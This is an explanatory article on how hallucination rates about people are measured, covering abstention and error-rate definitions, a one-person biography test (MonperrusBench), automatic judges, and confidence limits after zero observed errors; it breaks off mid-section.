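# Measuring hallucination rates on biographical questions, and whether short tests can tell models apart

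## How errors about people are counted

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text piece by piece by repeatedly picking a likely continuation. They learn many facts from their training text, but they also hallucinate, which means they present plausible false statements as fact. Researchers measure how often this happens by asking a model questions with known answers and counting the wrong replies. Many of these questions are about people, such as when someone was born, who supervised a thesis or whom a linguist married. The hallucination rate depends heavily on how the tester treats questions that the model leaves unanswered, so two published rates can differ for that reason alone.

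OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives a small example. The researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, and got three different titles, all wrong. They also asked for his birthday and got three dates, all wrong. A wrong date looks like a right one, so a reader who does not already know the date cannot tell from the answer that it is wrong.

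Longer answers can contain more serious errors, mixed with correct details. In August 2024 Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen in Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was. The answer, which the BBC reproduced in *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, falsely said he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received 21 years in prison. According to *AI hallucinations* (2025), a statement by noyb, the privacy group that filed a complaint for him, the answer also correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town.

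Biographical questions suit this kind of testing because many facts about people are specific and easy to check. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions on many subjects, each with a single indisputable answer. About a quarter of the answers are people and a third are dates.

People also vary in fame, from heads of state to someone with one line on a university web page. This matters because a model learns from repetition. OpenAI argues that a model can't work out rare, arbitrary facts because they follow no pattern. A model that guesses a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of rarity directly, using 5,000 short questions generated from Wikipedia pages on all sorts of topics, with the pages sorted into ten levels of prominence.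 GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, both from 2024, hallucinated more on the obscure pages, and the Llama and Claude models left more of those questions unanswered.

Errors about people can also harm them. In April 2024, noyb complained to the Austrian privacy regulator that ChatGPT's false statements broke European data protection law (Fortune, 2024). The complaint concerned a public figure's date of birth. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block the date on certain prompts but could not correct it. In a more serious case, a Delaware judge ruled in July 2026 that the conservative activist Robby Starbuck could go ahead with a defamation suit against Google, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). He alleges that Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, spread false accusations of sexual assault about him; the court has not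 yet tested those allegations. Lawsuits and complaints show little about how often models make such errors, which has to be measured by asking many questions and counting the false answers.

### Short answers, biographies and search

A tester can ask a model a short-answer question, such as "In what year was she born?", and grade the single reply. The tester can also ask for a free-form biography, which may contain dozens of statements, some true and some false, so graders usually split it into atomic claims (single checkable statements) and judge each one. Wei and colleagues chose short questions because they are much easier to grade, and left open whether a model that gives accurate short answers also writes accurate long ones.

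The format also affects how often a model answers. *HalluHard* (2026), a study of hallucination in long conversations, found that models replied "I don't know" substantially more often to short questions than in long open-ended writing. In tests by Bang and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku likewise left 64% of the short questions unanswered but only 9% of the prompts that called for a paragraph or more. Part of that gap is an artefact, because they took the long prompts only from the more prominent half of their pages to avoid having too few answers to grade.

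Another choice is whether the model may look things up. In a closed-book test, it answers from what it learned in training, without search or documents. Many products no longer work that way. ChatGPT now searches the web when a user asks who someone is, and noyb acknowledges that the murder story about Holmen has stopped appearing. A closed-book error rate describes what a model has retained and how it behaves near the limits of that knowledge. It poorly predicts how often the same model will be wrong about a person with search switched on, when it may find the right page or, arguably just as easily, a page about someone else with the same name.

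### Three outcomes and five rates

Each reply to a short question is counted as correct, wrong or no answer. Wei and colleagues illustrate this with a question about which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct and "Virgil van Dijk" is wrong. A reply that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too is also wrong, because a false statement counts as an error even when it is hedged. "I don't know" counts as no answer, and so does advice to look it up online.

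In large tests another language model usually does the grading, and it makes mistakes. The grader that Bang and colleagues used judged correctness accurately in about 96% of the cases they checked. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, had people label 900 answers and found that automatic labels agreed with a human annotator substantially less well than two human annotators agreed with each other. A common fault was marking true details as hallucinations because the reference answer did not contain them. For example, if the reference gives only a birth year and the model correctly gives the full date, a strict grader may count that as an error. Some questions are also defective, and SimpleQA's makers estimate that this affects about 3% of theirs. A gap of two or three points between models may therefore come from the grading.

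Researchers also disagree about what "hallucination" means. Bang and colleagues reserve the word for output inconsistent with the training data or with text the user supplied. By their definition, a model that names a company's former chief executive as the current one because its training ended before the handover has made a factual error but has not hallucinated. The distinction is reasonable, but a tester who cannot inspect the training data cannot be sure of applying it correctly, and a plain count of wrong answers does not require it.

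Suppose a tester asks *N* questions, and the model gets *C* right, gets *W* wrong and leaves *U* unanswered, so that *N* = *C* + *W* + *U*. Five rates follow:

- Coverage, the share of questions the model tries to answer: (*C* + *W*) / *N*
- Accuracy: *C* / *N*
- Overall error rate: *W* / *N*
- Error rate when answering: *W* / (*C* + *W*)
- Net score: (*C* − *W*) / *N*

The two error rates have the same numerator but different denominators, so the overall error rate equals coverage multiplied by the error rate when answering. A model can therefore lower its overall error rate by being right more often when it answers, or by answering fewer questions.

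Publications use "hallucination rate" for two measures. OpenAI divides wrong answers by all questions (the overall error rate), while Bang and colleagues divide them by attempted questions (the error rate when answering). The choice makes a large difference in OpenAI's own comparison of two of its models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and left 1% unanswered; gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and left 52% unanswered. The overall error rate fell by almost two thirds, from 75% to 26%, while the error rate when answering fell from 76% (75 of 99) to 54% (26 of 48). The newer model was still more accurate when it answered, but most of the drop in the overall rate came from answering about half as many questions.

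The other rates are also in current use. The UK AI Security Institute's *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, a page of documentation for its testing code, lists the share correct among attempted questions, which is 100% minus the error rate when answering. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports net scores on a closed-book test. Mythos 5.1 answered more questions than its predecessor, Mythos 5, so it had more right answers and more wrong ones, and the two models' net scores were nearly equal.

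Coverage also depends on the instructions a model is given, so a coverage figure means little without them. The research group Epoch AI tells models that "This is a guessing game, not a test", asks for a single best guess, and reports only the share correct, according to its page on *SimpleQA Verified*. The same model would presumably answer fewer questions if it were allowed to say "I don't know".

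### Abstention and refusal

A model can leave a question unanswered by abstaining or refusing. An abstention is a response that states uncertainty or a lack of knowledge instead of giving an answer. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built from a database of linked facts, also treats abstention as an expression of uncertainty. A refusal withholds an answer because of a rule, such as a privacy policy, regardless of whether the model could answer correctly.

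Questions about people can produce both false answers and non-answers. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever certain names came up. Asked who Jonathan Zittrain was, it replied "I'm unable to produce a response", according to the Berkman Klein Center (2024), the Harvard institute he directs. A report in the AI Incident Database attributes this to a hard-coded filter that stopped the text before it reached the user. Another blocked name was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. TechSpot reports that ChatGPT had falsely said he went to prison for bribery, when he was in fact the whistleblower, and that OpenAI added the filter after he threatened to sue. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) pointed out that the block affected only the consumer apps, and developers using OpenAI's programming interface could still get the names.

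Counting the Hood reply as an abstention would wrongly credit the model with caution, because the filter caused the refusal. The way refusals are counted can change a score greatly. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how the evaluation company Vals AI scored Claude Fable 5 on graduate-level science questions, some of which its safeguards blocked. The score was 93% when a weaker Claude model answered the blocked questions and 56% when every refusal counted as a failure. Those questions were not about people, but a strict privacy rule could distort a biographical test in the same way. It seems safest to report refusals separately from abstentions. Bang and colleagues, however, use "refusal" for replies in which a model says it lacks the knowledge, which are abstentions.

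How useful abstention is depends on calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. In an example from OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), a well-calibrated model is correct on 75% of the answers for which it states 75% confidence. Testers can measure calibration by asking the model for a percentage, or by asking it the same question 100 times and checking whether the answers it gives most often are also the most accurate.

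### Two models and 100 questions

An invented example shows how much the rates can differ. Two models are asked the same 100 questions about people. Model A gets 40 right and 10 wrong and abstains on 50. Model B gets 70 right and 20 wrong and abstains on 10.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 50% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 40% | 70% |
| Overall error rate | 10% | 20% |
| Error rate when answering | 20% (10 of 50) | 22% (20 of 90) |
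| Net score | 30% | 50% |

A hallucinates half as often as B, almost entirely because it leaves more questions unanswered. When A does answer, the answer has a one-in-five chance of being wrong, and with B the chance is only slightly higher.

Which model is better depends on how heavily testers penalise wrong answers. B gives 30 more correct answers than A but also 10 more wrong ones, so B has the higher net score (right answers minus wrong answers). Wei and colleagues suggest that testers choose a penalty to fit the use. If each wrong answer loses three points, the models tie at 10 points each (40 − 30 and 70 − 60). A leads with any heavier penalty, which is easy to defend for false claims about crimes.

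Real results can be more lopsided than this. On the short questions of Bang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, abstained 83% of the time and got 9% right, so it was wrong on about 8% of all questions. GPT-4o abstained 4% of the time and got 53% right, so it was wrong on about 43%. By that measure the small model looks five times as reliable, but when the models did answer, Llama was wrong 48% of the time and GPT-4o 45%.

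A model that never answers has an overall error rate of zero on any set of questions, and its coverage, accuracy and net score are also zero. Its error rate when answering is undefined, because it would be zero divided by zero.

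## One professor's biography: MonperrusBench

Martin Monperrus (2026), in *MonperrusBench*, gave dozens of language models the same request, "biography of Martin Monperrus", and counted the false statements in each reply. He is a professor of software engineering at KTH in Stockholm, and his university page, *Martin Monperrus*, describes research on programs that repair other programs. Thirteen models made no mistakes, and he concluded that "Zero-hallucination is achievable". The test used one question and one reply per model, which is weak evidence for such a general claim.

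### Why he tested models on himself

Monperrus collected the replies between April 2025 and February 2026 through the programming interfaces of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and of Hugging Face and OpenRouter, two services that offer models from many developers. Because he did not use the consumer apps, the models presumably answered closed-book. He gave no instructions about length, format or what to do when unsure, since he wanted to see each model's default behaviour. Where he could, he set the temperature to 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each next piece of text, and at 0 it always chooses the most likely one.

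His main argument for the design is that he can tell true claims about himself from false ones, whereas graders who depend on incomplete reference answers sometimes mark true details as false. Much of his career is public. *Short biography of Martin Monperrus* lists his doctorate from Rennes in 2008, his master's degree from Compiègne and his posts at Darmstadt, Lille and KTH, so any careful reader could catch a wrong university. But no web page lists the awards he has not won or the hobbies he does not have, so his own word is more reliable than a search for claims of that kind.

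He also has no known namesake, so a model can't confuse him with someone else. This is an advantage because namesakes are hard to screen out. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) put 1,400 factual questions to 201 models, including 345 about computer scientists. Li left out the names most likely to cause confusion before the test began, but an automatic check still flagged 59 of the researchers because another well-cited author had exactly the same name.

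The remaining argument is shakier. It is that he is not famous, so questions about him should resemble questions about ordinary people, and the models are less likely to have memorised the answers. But his own web page calls him "widely recognized as a pioneer of AI-assisted coding" and records his election as a Fellow of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, from January 2026. He is obscure compared with a head of state, but far better documented than most private citizens.

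### The false statements

The abstract of the report speaks of 29 models, while the full table has 33 rows.

| False statements | Models |
|---|---|
| 0 | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| 1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 2 | GPT-5.1, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 3 1B |
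| 4 | Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Grok 3, o1-mini, DeepSeek V3.1 |
| 5 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Molmo 2 8B |
| 7 | GPT-4, o4-mini, DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 32B |
| 8 | Kimi K2 |
| 9 | Grok 4 |
| 10 or more | gpt-oss-20b |

The median is two. The seven models with seven or more errors account for over half of the total.

Most of the invented details about Monperrus are plausible for a software professor. GPT-4 and gpt-oss-20b gave his birth year as 1978 instead of 1981. Grok 4 named the wrong thesis supervisor, Mireille Ducassé instead of Jean-Marc Jézéquel, and added an interest in photography. His thesis was on model-driven software engineering, but four models each gave a different wrong topic: aspect-oriented programming, genetic algorithms, debugging and program analysis. Gemini 3 Pro invented a research post at McGill University, and DeepSeek V3.1 invented one at Gothenburg. Several models made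 up a name for his research group, usually with an acronym such as SOFT or SWIT. Three models produced the same false claim, that he had won funding from the European Research Council.

One reply is enough to show that a model hallucinates, and Grok 4 presented a false supervisor as fact. The examples also show which details of an academic's life the models tended to make up, which is useful to anyone who has to check a generated biography.

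The error totals are less reliable than the examples, so a difference of one between two models means nothing. A doctorate dated one year too early counts the same as a fabricated award. Grok 3 credited Monperrus with a tool called AstOrGen, when he did write one called Astor, and DeepSeek V3.1 credited him with RepairThemAll, which his former students wrote without him. Monperrus was the only marker, and another might have accepted one of these near misses. He also reports eight errors for GPT-4 in the text but seven in the table.

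### Automatic judges

Marking by hand is slow, so Monperrus also tried language models as judges. He compiled one list of the false statements he had found across all the models. He then gave a judge a biography and the list, asked it to pick out the listed errors that appeared in the biography, and compared its picks with his own marks.

He scored the judges by F1, which combines precision, the share of a judge's picks that were real errors, with recall, the share of the real errors that it picked. The formula is

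F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and the result is high only when both are high. A judge that flagged everything would have perfect recall and poor precision.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

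Gemini 3 Pro's figures are consistent with finding 77 of 88 errors and raising one false alarm. Claude Opus 4.5 found a few more errors, but over a quarter of the items it flagged were not errors. The unrounded recall figures fit a total of 88 errors for the three best judges but 100 for the other two, so the five judges seem to have had slightly different tasks.

A larger limitation, which Monperrus acknowledges, is that such a judge can only match errors already on the list. If a new model credited him with a Turing Award and no earlier model had made that mistake, even a perfect judge would miss it. New models are likely to make new errors, so an automated version of the test would undercount errors in the models it was meant to assess. A good score as a judge also doesn't imply accuracy as a biographer. Gemini 3 Pro made four errors in its own account of his life, and finding a listed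 error in a text is presumably easier than recalling the facts.

### Errors per reply and errors per claim

The report's subtitle mentions a hallucination rate, but the table gives error counts. Monperrus recorded only the wrong claims, so there is no total to divide the errors by.

This matters because the biographies varied widely in length. The longest, from gpt-oss-20b, was eight times as long as the shortest, from GPT-5 nano, and these two models are also at opposite ends of the table. If gpt-oss-20b made exactly ten errors, a text one-eighth as long with the same density of errors would contain about one. GPT-5 nano could therefore have made no errors with only a slightly lower error rate, or with the same rate and some luck.

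Length also changes the share of claims that are wrong. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and varied only the number of words requested. The share of wrong claims rose from about 5.5% at 100 words to about 9.5% at 500 words. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, the same model makes between eight and nine times as many errors in the longer biography.

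To find the cause, they also tested whether an early mistake leads to later ones. They put a false detail into the opening sentence and let GPT-4o continue, but the rest of the biography was about as accurate as before. The better explanation was that the model starts with details it recalls reliably and moves on to less reliable ones if it has to keep writing about the same person. A model that writes short biographies by default will therefore tend to make fewer claims, and those claims will tend to be more reliable.

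The raw count is defensible because someone who types a name into a chatbot gets the default reply, at its default length, and may care how many falsehoods it contains. By that standard, the gaps at the bottom of the table are informative. Grok 4's reply contained nine false statements and GPT-5's contained none, a difference that borderline marking can't explain. Length probably doesn't fully explain gpt-oss-20b's result either. Its reply had at least ten errors in 68 bullet points, while Gemini 3 Pro's had four in 40. Bullet points are a crude unit, but gpt-oss-20b also made more errors per bullet point.

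Replies that scored zero also differ. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a biography with separate sections on his career, research, publications, open-source work, teaching and professional service, and Monperrus found nothing false in it. This is more impressive than an error-free reply from GPT-5 nano, though the table gives both the same score. Even a long text can avoid errors by being vague, since a claim like "he has supervised many students" is hard to get wrong.

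### Models that said little

The table omits Qwen3-235B, which replied that there was no widely recognised figure called Martin Monperrus and gave no biography. Monperrus accepts the statement as correct and calls the missing biography "a different kind of failure". Leaving the model out was sensible, because it would have tied for first place on a count of false statements. But a model that writes two safe sentences and then stops has a weaker form of the same advantage, and it would stay in the table.

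Some of the models with no errors may have avoided them by saying less. Monperrus lists twelve models that wrote in the first person, giving "I don't have" as an example, and six of them are among the thirteen with no errors. GPT-5 also advised the reader to check other sources for accurate and current information. Monperrus considers this good practice, and it probably is, but it also suggests that these models left some things out. The evidence is weak, because Grok 4 is on the same list and made nine errors.

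Differences in knowledge do not explain the ranking well. Li's questions cover institutions, places and much else besides people, and an abstention earns no more than a wrong answer, so the score reflects how many facts a model can produce. Here are ten of the models that took both tests:

| Model | False statements about Monperrus | Correct in Li's test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 71.1% |
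| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 79.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2 | 68.7% |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 65.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2 | 54.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 51.1% |
| Grok 3 | 4 | 76.8% |
| GPT-4 | 7 | 68.6% |
| Grok 4 | 9 | 76.6% |

The two columns are almost unrelated. Grok 4 and GPT-5 score about the same on Li's test of knowledge but are at opposite ends of the range on Monperrus's test. Claude Opus 4 has the lowest score of the ten on Li's test, yet it made only two false statements on Monperrus's.

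Gemma 3 1B is an even odder case, because it ties with Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1 in Monperrus's table. It has one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that hold what a model has learned, and is small enough to run on a phone. Li's curve relating size to accuracy implies that a model this size would get only about a quarter of the questions right. Monperrus cautiously suggests that smaller models invent details more often, but in several of his pairs the smaller model did better: GPT-4o mini beat GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 beat Claude Opus 4. Perhaps the larger models knew more about him and risked more claims. Each model gave only one reply, so these differences could also be chance.

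### One reply about one person

GPT-5 made no errors in August 2025, GPT-5.1 made two in November, and GPT-5.2 made none in December. Monperrus takes the two errors as a sign that the leading companies have not permanently solved hallucination, but the abstract lists the "gpt-5 family" among the models that did not hallucinate. It is hard to say whether GPT-5.1 was really worse, because a second request might have produced a different count.

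Temperature 0 often fails to prevent this, though in theory it should, since the most likely continuation is always the same. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a version of Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. This happens because a server handles several users' requests together, in batches whose size depends on how busy it is. The batch size affects the order in which the chip adds up numbers, and so how it rounds them. Occasionally the rounding changes which of two almost equally likely words the model picks. All 1,000 texts agreed for the first 102 word pieces. Then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City".

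Both of those are true, so that split would not have changed an error count. But a model may assign almost equal probability to several wrong answers about a professor's thesis topic, and perhaps to the right one, and then the same small disturbance could matter more. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the problem is especially severe in reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, because a tiny early difference can lead to a different chain of reasoning. Monperrus's table includes several such models, among them o4-mini and DeepSeek R1. Ten replies from each model would have shown how much the counts vary, but would have required ten times as much marking.

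Even with more replies, the test would cover only one person. Li found that the same model can respond entirely differently to two researchers with similar citation figures, and that models recognise researchers known for work of broad impact more reliably than those with many incremental papers. A model might therefore do well on Monperrus and badly on one of his colleagues. Monperrus's plans for the test include adding more researchers.

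Staufer and Morehouse (2026) used first-hand knowledge on a larger scale. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, 303 residents of the European Union entered their names into a tool and judged GPT-4o's guesses about them. They rated 45% of its top guesses correct. The figure was 94% for sex or gender, and the model did worst on height, weight and date of birth. Accuracy was about 61% for details that people had seen or put online, and 32% for the rest. The 45% can't be compared with Monperrus's counts, because the tool pressed the model for a guess and included the first two letters of the true answer among its prompts. But the spread shows how much a test's result depends on which person and which facts the tester chooses.

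Hallucination rates also depend on the subject. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports results from HalluHard, which asks models difficult questions about law, medicine, research and programming in three-turn conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 38% of cases with search. Neither model had made an error about Monperrus. The claim that "Zero-hallucination is achievable" is true of one reply about one professor, but it was already false for these two models on harder questions.

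## What zero errors in a short test shows

A model that answers every question in a short test correctly can still have an error rate well above zero, because the test may not have included the questions it gets wrong. The fewer questions the model answered, the higher its error rate could plausibly be.

### The upper limit after zero errors

Suppose a model never abstains and gives wrong answers to a share *p* of all the questions a tester might ask. The tester picks *n* of them at random. Each answer has a 1 − *p* chance of being right, so the chance that all *n* are right is

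(1 − p)^n

With an error rate of 5% and 20 questions, this comes to 36%, so a perfect score would be unremarkable. With an error rate of 30% it is less than 0.1%, and the tester can reasonably rule that rate out. The conventional cut-off is 5%. Setting the chance of a perfect score to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest error rate that the tester can't rule out:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

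Statisticians call this value the 95% upper confidence limit. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, or about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is close to 3/*n*.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" for doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major blood-vessel injury. The upper limits on the rate of such injuries still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series.

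| Questions, all answered correctly | Exact upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

If the aim is to learn how often a model's biographies contain an error, each of the thirteen models that wrote one error-free biography of Monperrus gives only one observation. The exact upper limit on its error rate is then 95%.

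A model needs 59 correct answers in a row to bring the upper limit on its error rate below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies the same formula to false alarms from a detector of AI-written text, and finds that a limit below 0.1% requires 2,995 documents without a false alarm. A longer test with an error can also be better evidence of a low error rate than a shorter test without one. One error in 100 questions gives an upper limit of 4.7%, while no errors in 50 gives 5.8%.

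The limit is not an estimate of the error rate. Twenty correct answers out of 20 fit a true rate of 1% very well and a true rate of 10% tolerably, since a model with a 10% error rate would get a perfect score about one time in eight. The 95% means that if testers calculated such limits for many tests, the limit would fall below the true rate at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the true rate lies below the limit from a particular test.

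### Abstention leaves fewer answers to count

When a model may abstain, *n* includes every question for the overall error rate, but only the answered questions for the error rate among answers.

Suppose a model answers five of 50 test questions, all correctly. The upper limit is 5.8% for its overall error rate and 45% for its error rate when it answers. The second limit would be 26% if it had answered 10 questions, all correctly, and 11% if it had answered 25.

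Both limits are valid, but the 5.8% limit holds only while the model abstains as often as it did in the test. If a developer changes the instructions and the model starts to answer all 50 questions, the old result doesn't cover the 45 new answers. Even the 45% limit applies only to the kind of question the model answered in the test, and those questions were presumably the easiest for it.

A reported hallucination rate of 0% could come from five correct answers or from 50, so readers also need the number of answers to work out an upper limit on the true error rate. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of hallucination in five models, excludes abstentions from its error rates, reports coverage separately and gives confidence intervals with its proportions.

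### Why the usual margin of error fails

Many evaluations report a margin of error using the formula

error rate ± 1.96 × √(error rate × (1 − error rate) / n)

where the error rate is the one observed in the test. If it is zero, everything after the ± sign is zero as well, and the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes this as "implying certainty simply because no events were observed". The formula also behaves badly just above zero. One error in 20 questions gives an interval from −4.6% to 14.6%, and a negative error rate is impossible.

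The formula rests on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve more closely as their number grows. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that tests with fewer than a few hundred questions are often too small to rely on it. They found some intervals with zero width and others that extended below 0% or above 100% in real results from a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-problem mathematics competition.

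They also measured the failure by simulation, drawing 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100% and simulating 200 tests for each, at lengths of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. A 95% interval should contain the true accuracy in 95% of tests. With 100 questions, intervals from the usual formula contained it in 92.5% of tests, and the percentage was lower for shorter tests.

The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over true accuracies spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and the formula does much worse near either end. For example, a model with a true error rate of 5% gets a perfect score on a 20-question test 36% of the time. Each time, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which excludes the true 5%. The 95% interval therefore contains the true error rate only about 64% of the time.

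The bootstrap, a popular alternative, doesn't help. It draws new samples at random from the test results and measures how much the score varies between them. If all the results are correct answers, every new sample contains only correct answers too, and the interval again has no width.

Three other methods do give a usable interval:

| Method | No errors in 20 | No errors in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0% |
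| Clopper–Pearson, upper limit only | 0% to 14% | 0% to 5.8% |
| Clopper–Pearson, two-sided | 0% to 17% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Wilson, two-sided | 0% to 16% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior, upper limit only | 0% to 13% | 0% to 5.7% |

The Clopper–Pearson method uses the exact probability of each number of errors, and the formula derived above gives its upper limit after zero errors. Standard software usually reports the two-sided version, which allows 2.5% at each end instead of 5% at one, so 0.025 replaces 0.05 and the interval is wider. Over repeated tests, the method's intervals contain the true error rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but Bowyer and colleagues consider them wider than necessary.

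The Wilson interval uses the same bell curve as the usual formula but calculates the standard error from each possible true rate instead of the observed one. It includes every rate *p* that is at most 1.96 standard errors from the observed rate. When the observed rate is zero, the highest such *p* is 3.84 / (*n* + 3.84), where 3.84 is 1.96 squared. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either this interval or a Bayesian one. Both performed well in their simulations of independent questions and are about as easy to calculate as the usual formula.

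A Bayesian interval starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each error rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. People often want to say that the error rate has a 95% probability of being below some value, and a Bayesian interval allows this, but only if they accept the prior. A uniform prior treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally plausible and, after n questions with no errors, gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)).

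The upper limit on the error rate depends heavily on the choice of prior when a test finds zero errors. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, compared several priors that statisticians regard as neutral and found that they led to very different limits. For 20 questions, the uniform prior gives a limit of 13%. The Jeffreys prior, also common, puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100% and gives 9%. Neutral priors with still more weight at the extremes can bring the limit arbitrarily close to zero.

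Winkler and colleagues therefore prefer a prior based on actual knowledge. Their example is a new contrast agent for X-rays, which 167 patients had received without a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the rate of serious reactions. The older agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and a prior centred on that figure lowers the limit to 0.11%.

With language models, prior knowledge may well raise the estimated error rate instead. Suppose a tester reasonably expects many errors about obscure people and chooses a prior equivalent to having seen four errors in ten earlier questions. After 20 correct answers, the tester's average estimate of the error rate would be 4/30, or 13%. With a uniform prior, it would be 1/22, or 4.5%. Anyone who publishes a Bayesian interval after zero errors should state the prior with it.

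### A 50-item test of an abstention method

*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) reports hallucination rates of 0% to 4% for a method that makes models abstain more reliably. The method combines an instruction to abstain when the evidence is insufficient with an automatic gate that blocks answers that look poorly supported. The gate checks whether repeated answers agree, whether rewording the question changes the answer, and how many of the answer's words appear in the text supplied with the question.

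Hintsanen wrote 50 items, ten of each of five kinds. The supplied text answered the question in only ten of them. In the other 40 it was missing, irrelevant or contradictory, or the prompt demanded a confident reply to an unanswerable question, so the right response was to abstain. The test used three older OpenAI models:

| Hallucination rate | Instruction alone | Gate alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
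| GPT-4o | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6% | 24% | 4% |

With no errors in 50 items, the upper limit on the error rate is 5.8%. Each kind of item, such as those that pressed for a confident answer, has only ten results, so its upper limit is 26%.

The test also sets only a loose upper limit on the error rate when the models answer. Under the instruction, with or without the gate, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each abstained on 41 items and answered nine, all correctly, which gives an upper limit of 28%. Each model also left one of the ten answerable items unanswered. Hintsanen reports this as 10% over-cautious abstention, but the Wilson interval for one in ten runs from about 2% to 40%, so this rate is just as uncertain.

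The paper counts a correct abstention as accurate, so a program that always printed "ABSTAIN" would have had no hallucinations and an accuracy of 80%, the same as GPT-4o mini with the gate alone. Only the results for the ten answerable items, a very small sample, can distinguish a useful method from that program.

Hintsanen concludes that near-zero hallucination required both parts of the method. The results on the 50 items don't support this for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which already scored zero with the instruction alone. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the improvement from 6% to 4% is a difference of one item.

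A second test is stronger evidence that the gate helps. Hintsanen gave the models 100 questions with no supporting text and counted any answer as a hallucination. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 38 of them with the instruction alone and none with the gate, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

The same test shows that a single zero can mean little. GPT-4o mini answered none of the 100 questions under the instruction alone, but two when the gate was added. The combined method blocks an answer if either the instruction or the gate would, so adding the gate should never let more answers through. Random variation between runs probably explains the difference, since Hintsanen used a temperature of 0.7. A true rate of around 1% or 2% would fit both results and is below the first result's upper limit of 3.0%. Hintsanen, who did no significance tests, presents the work as a proof of concept and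 calls for larger tests.

### Luck among many models

The limits so far apply to one model chosen before the test. If a tester tries dozens of models and then singles out those with no errors, some of them will be there by luck. The share of models that would get a perfect score depends on their true error rate and the length of the test:

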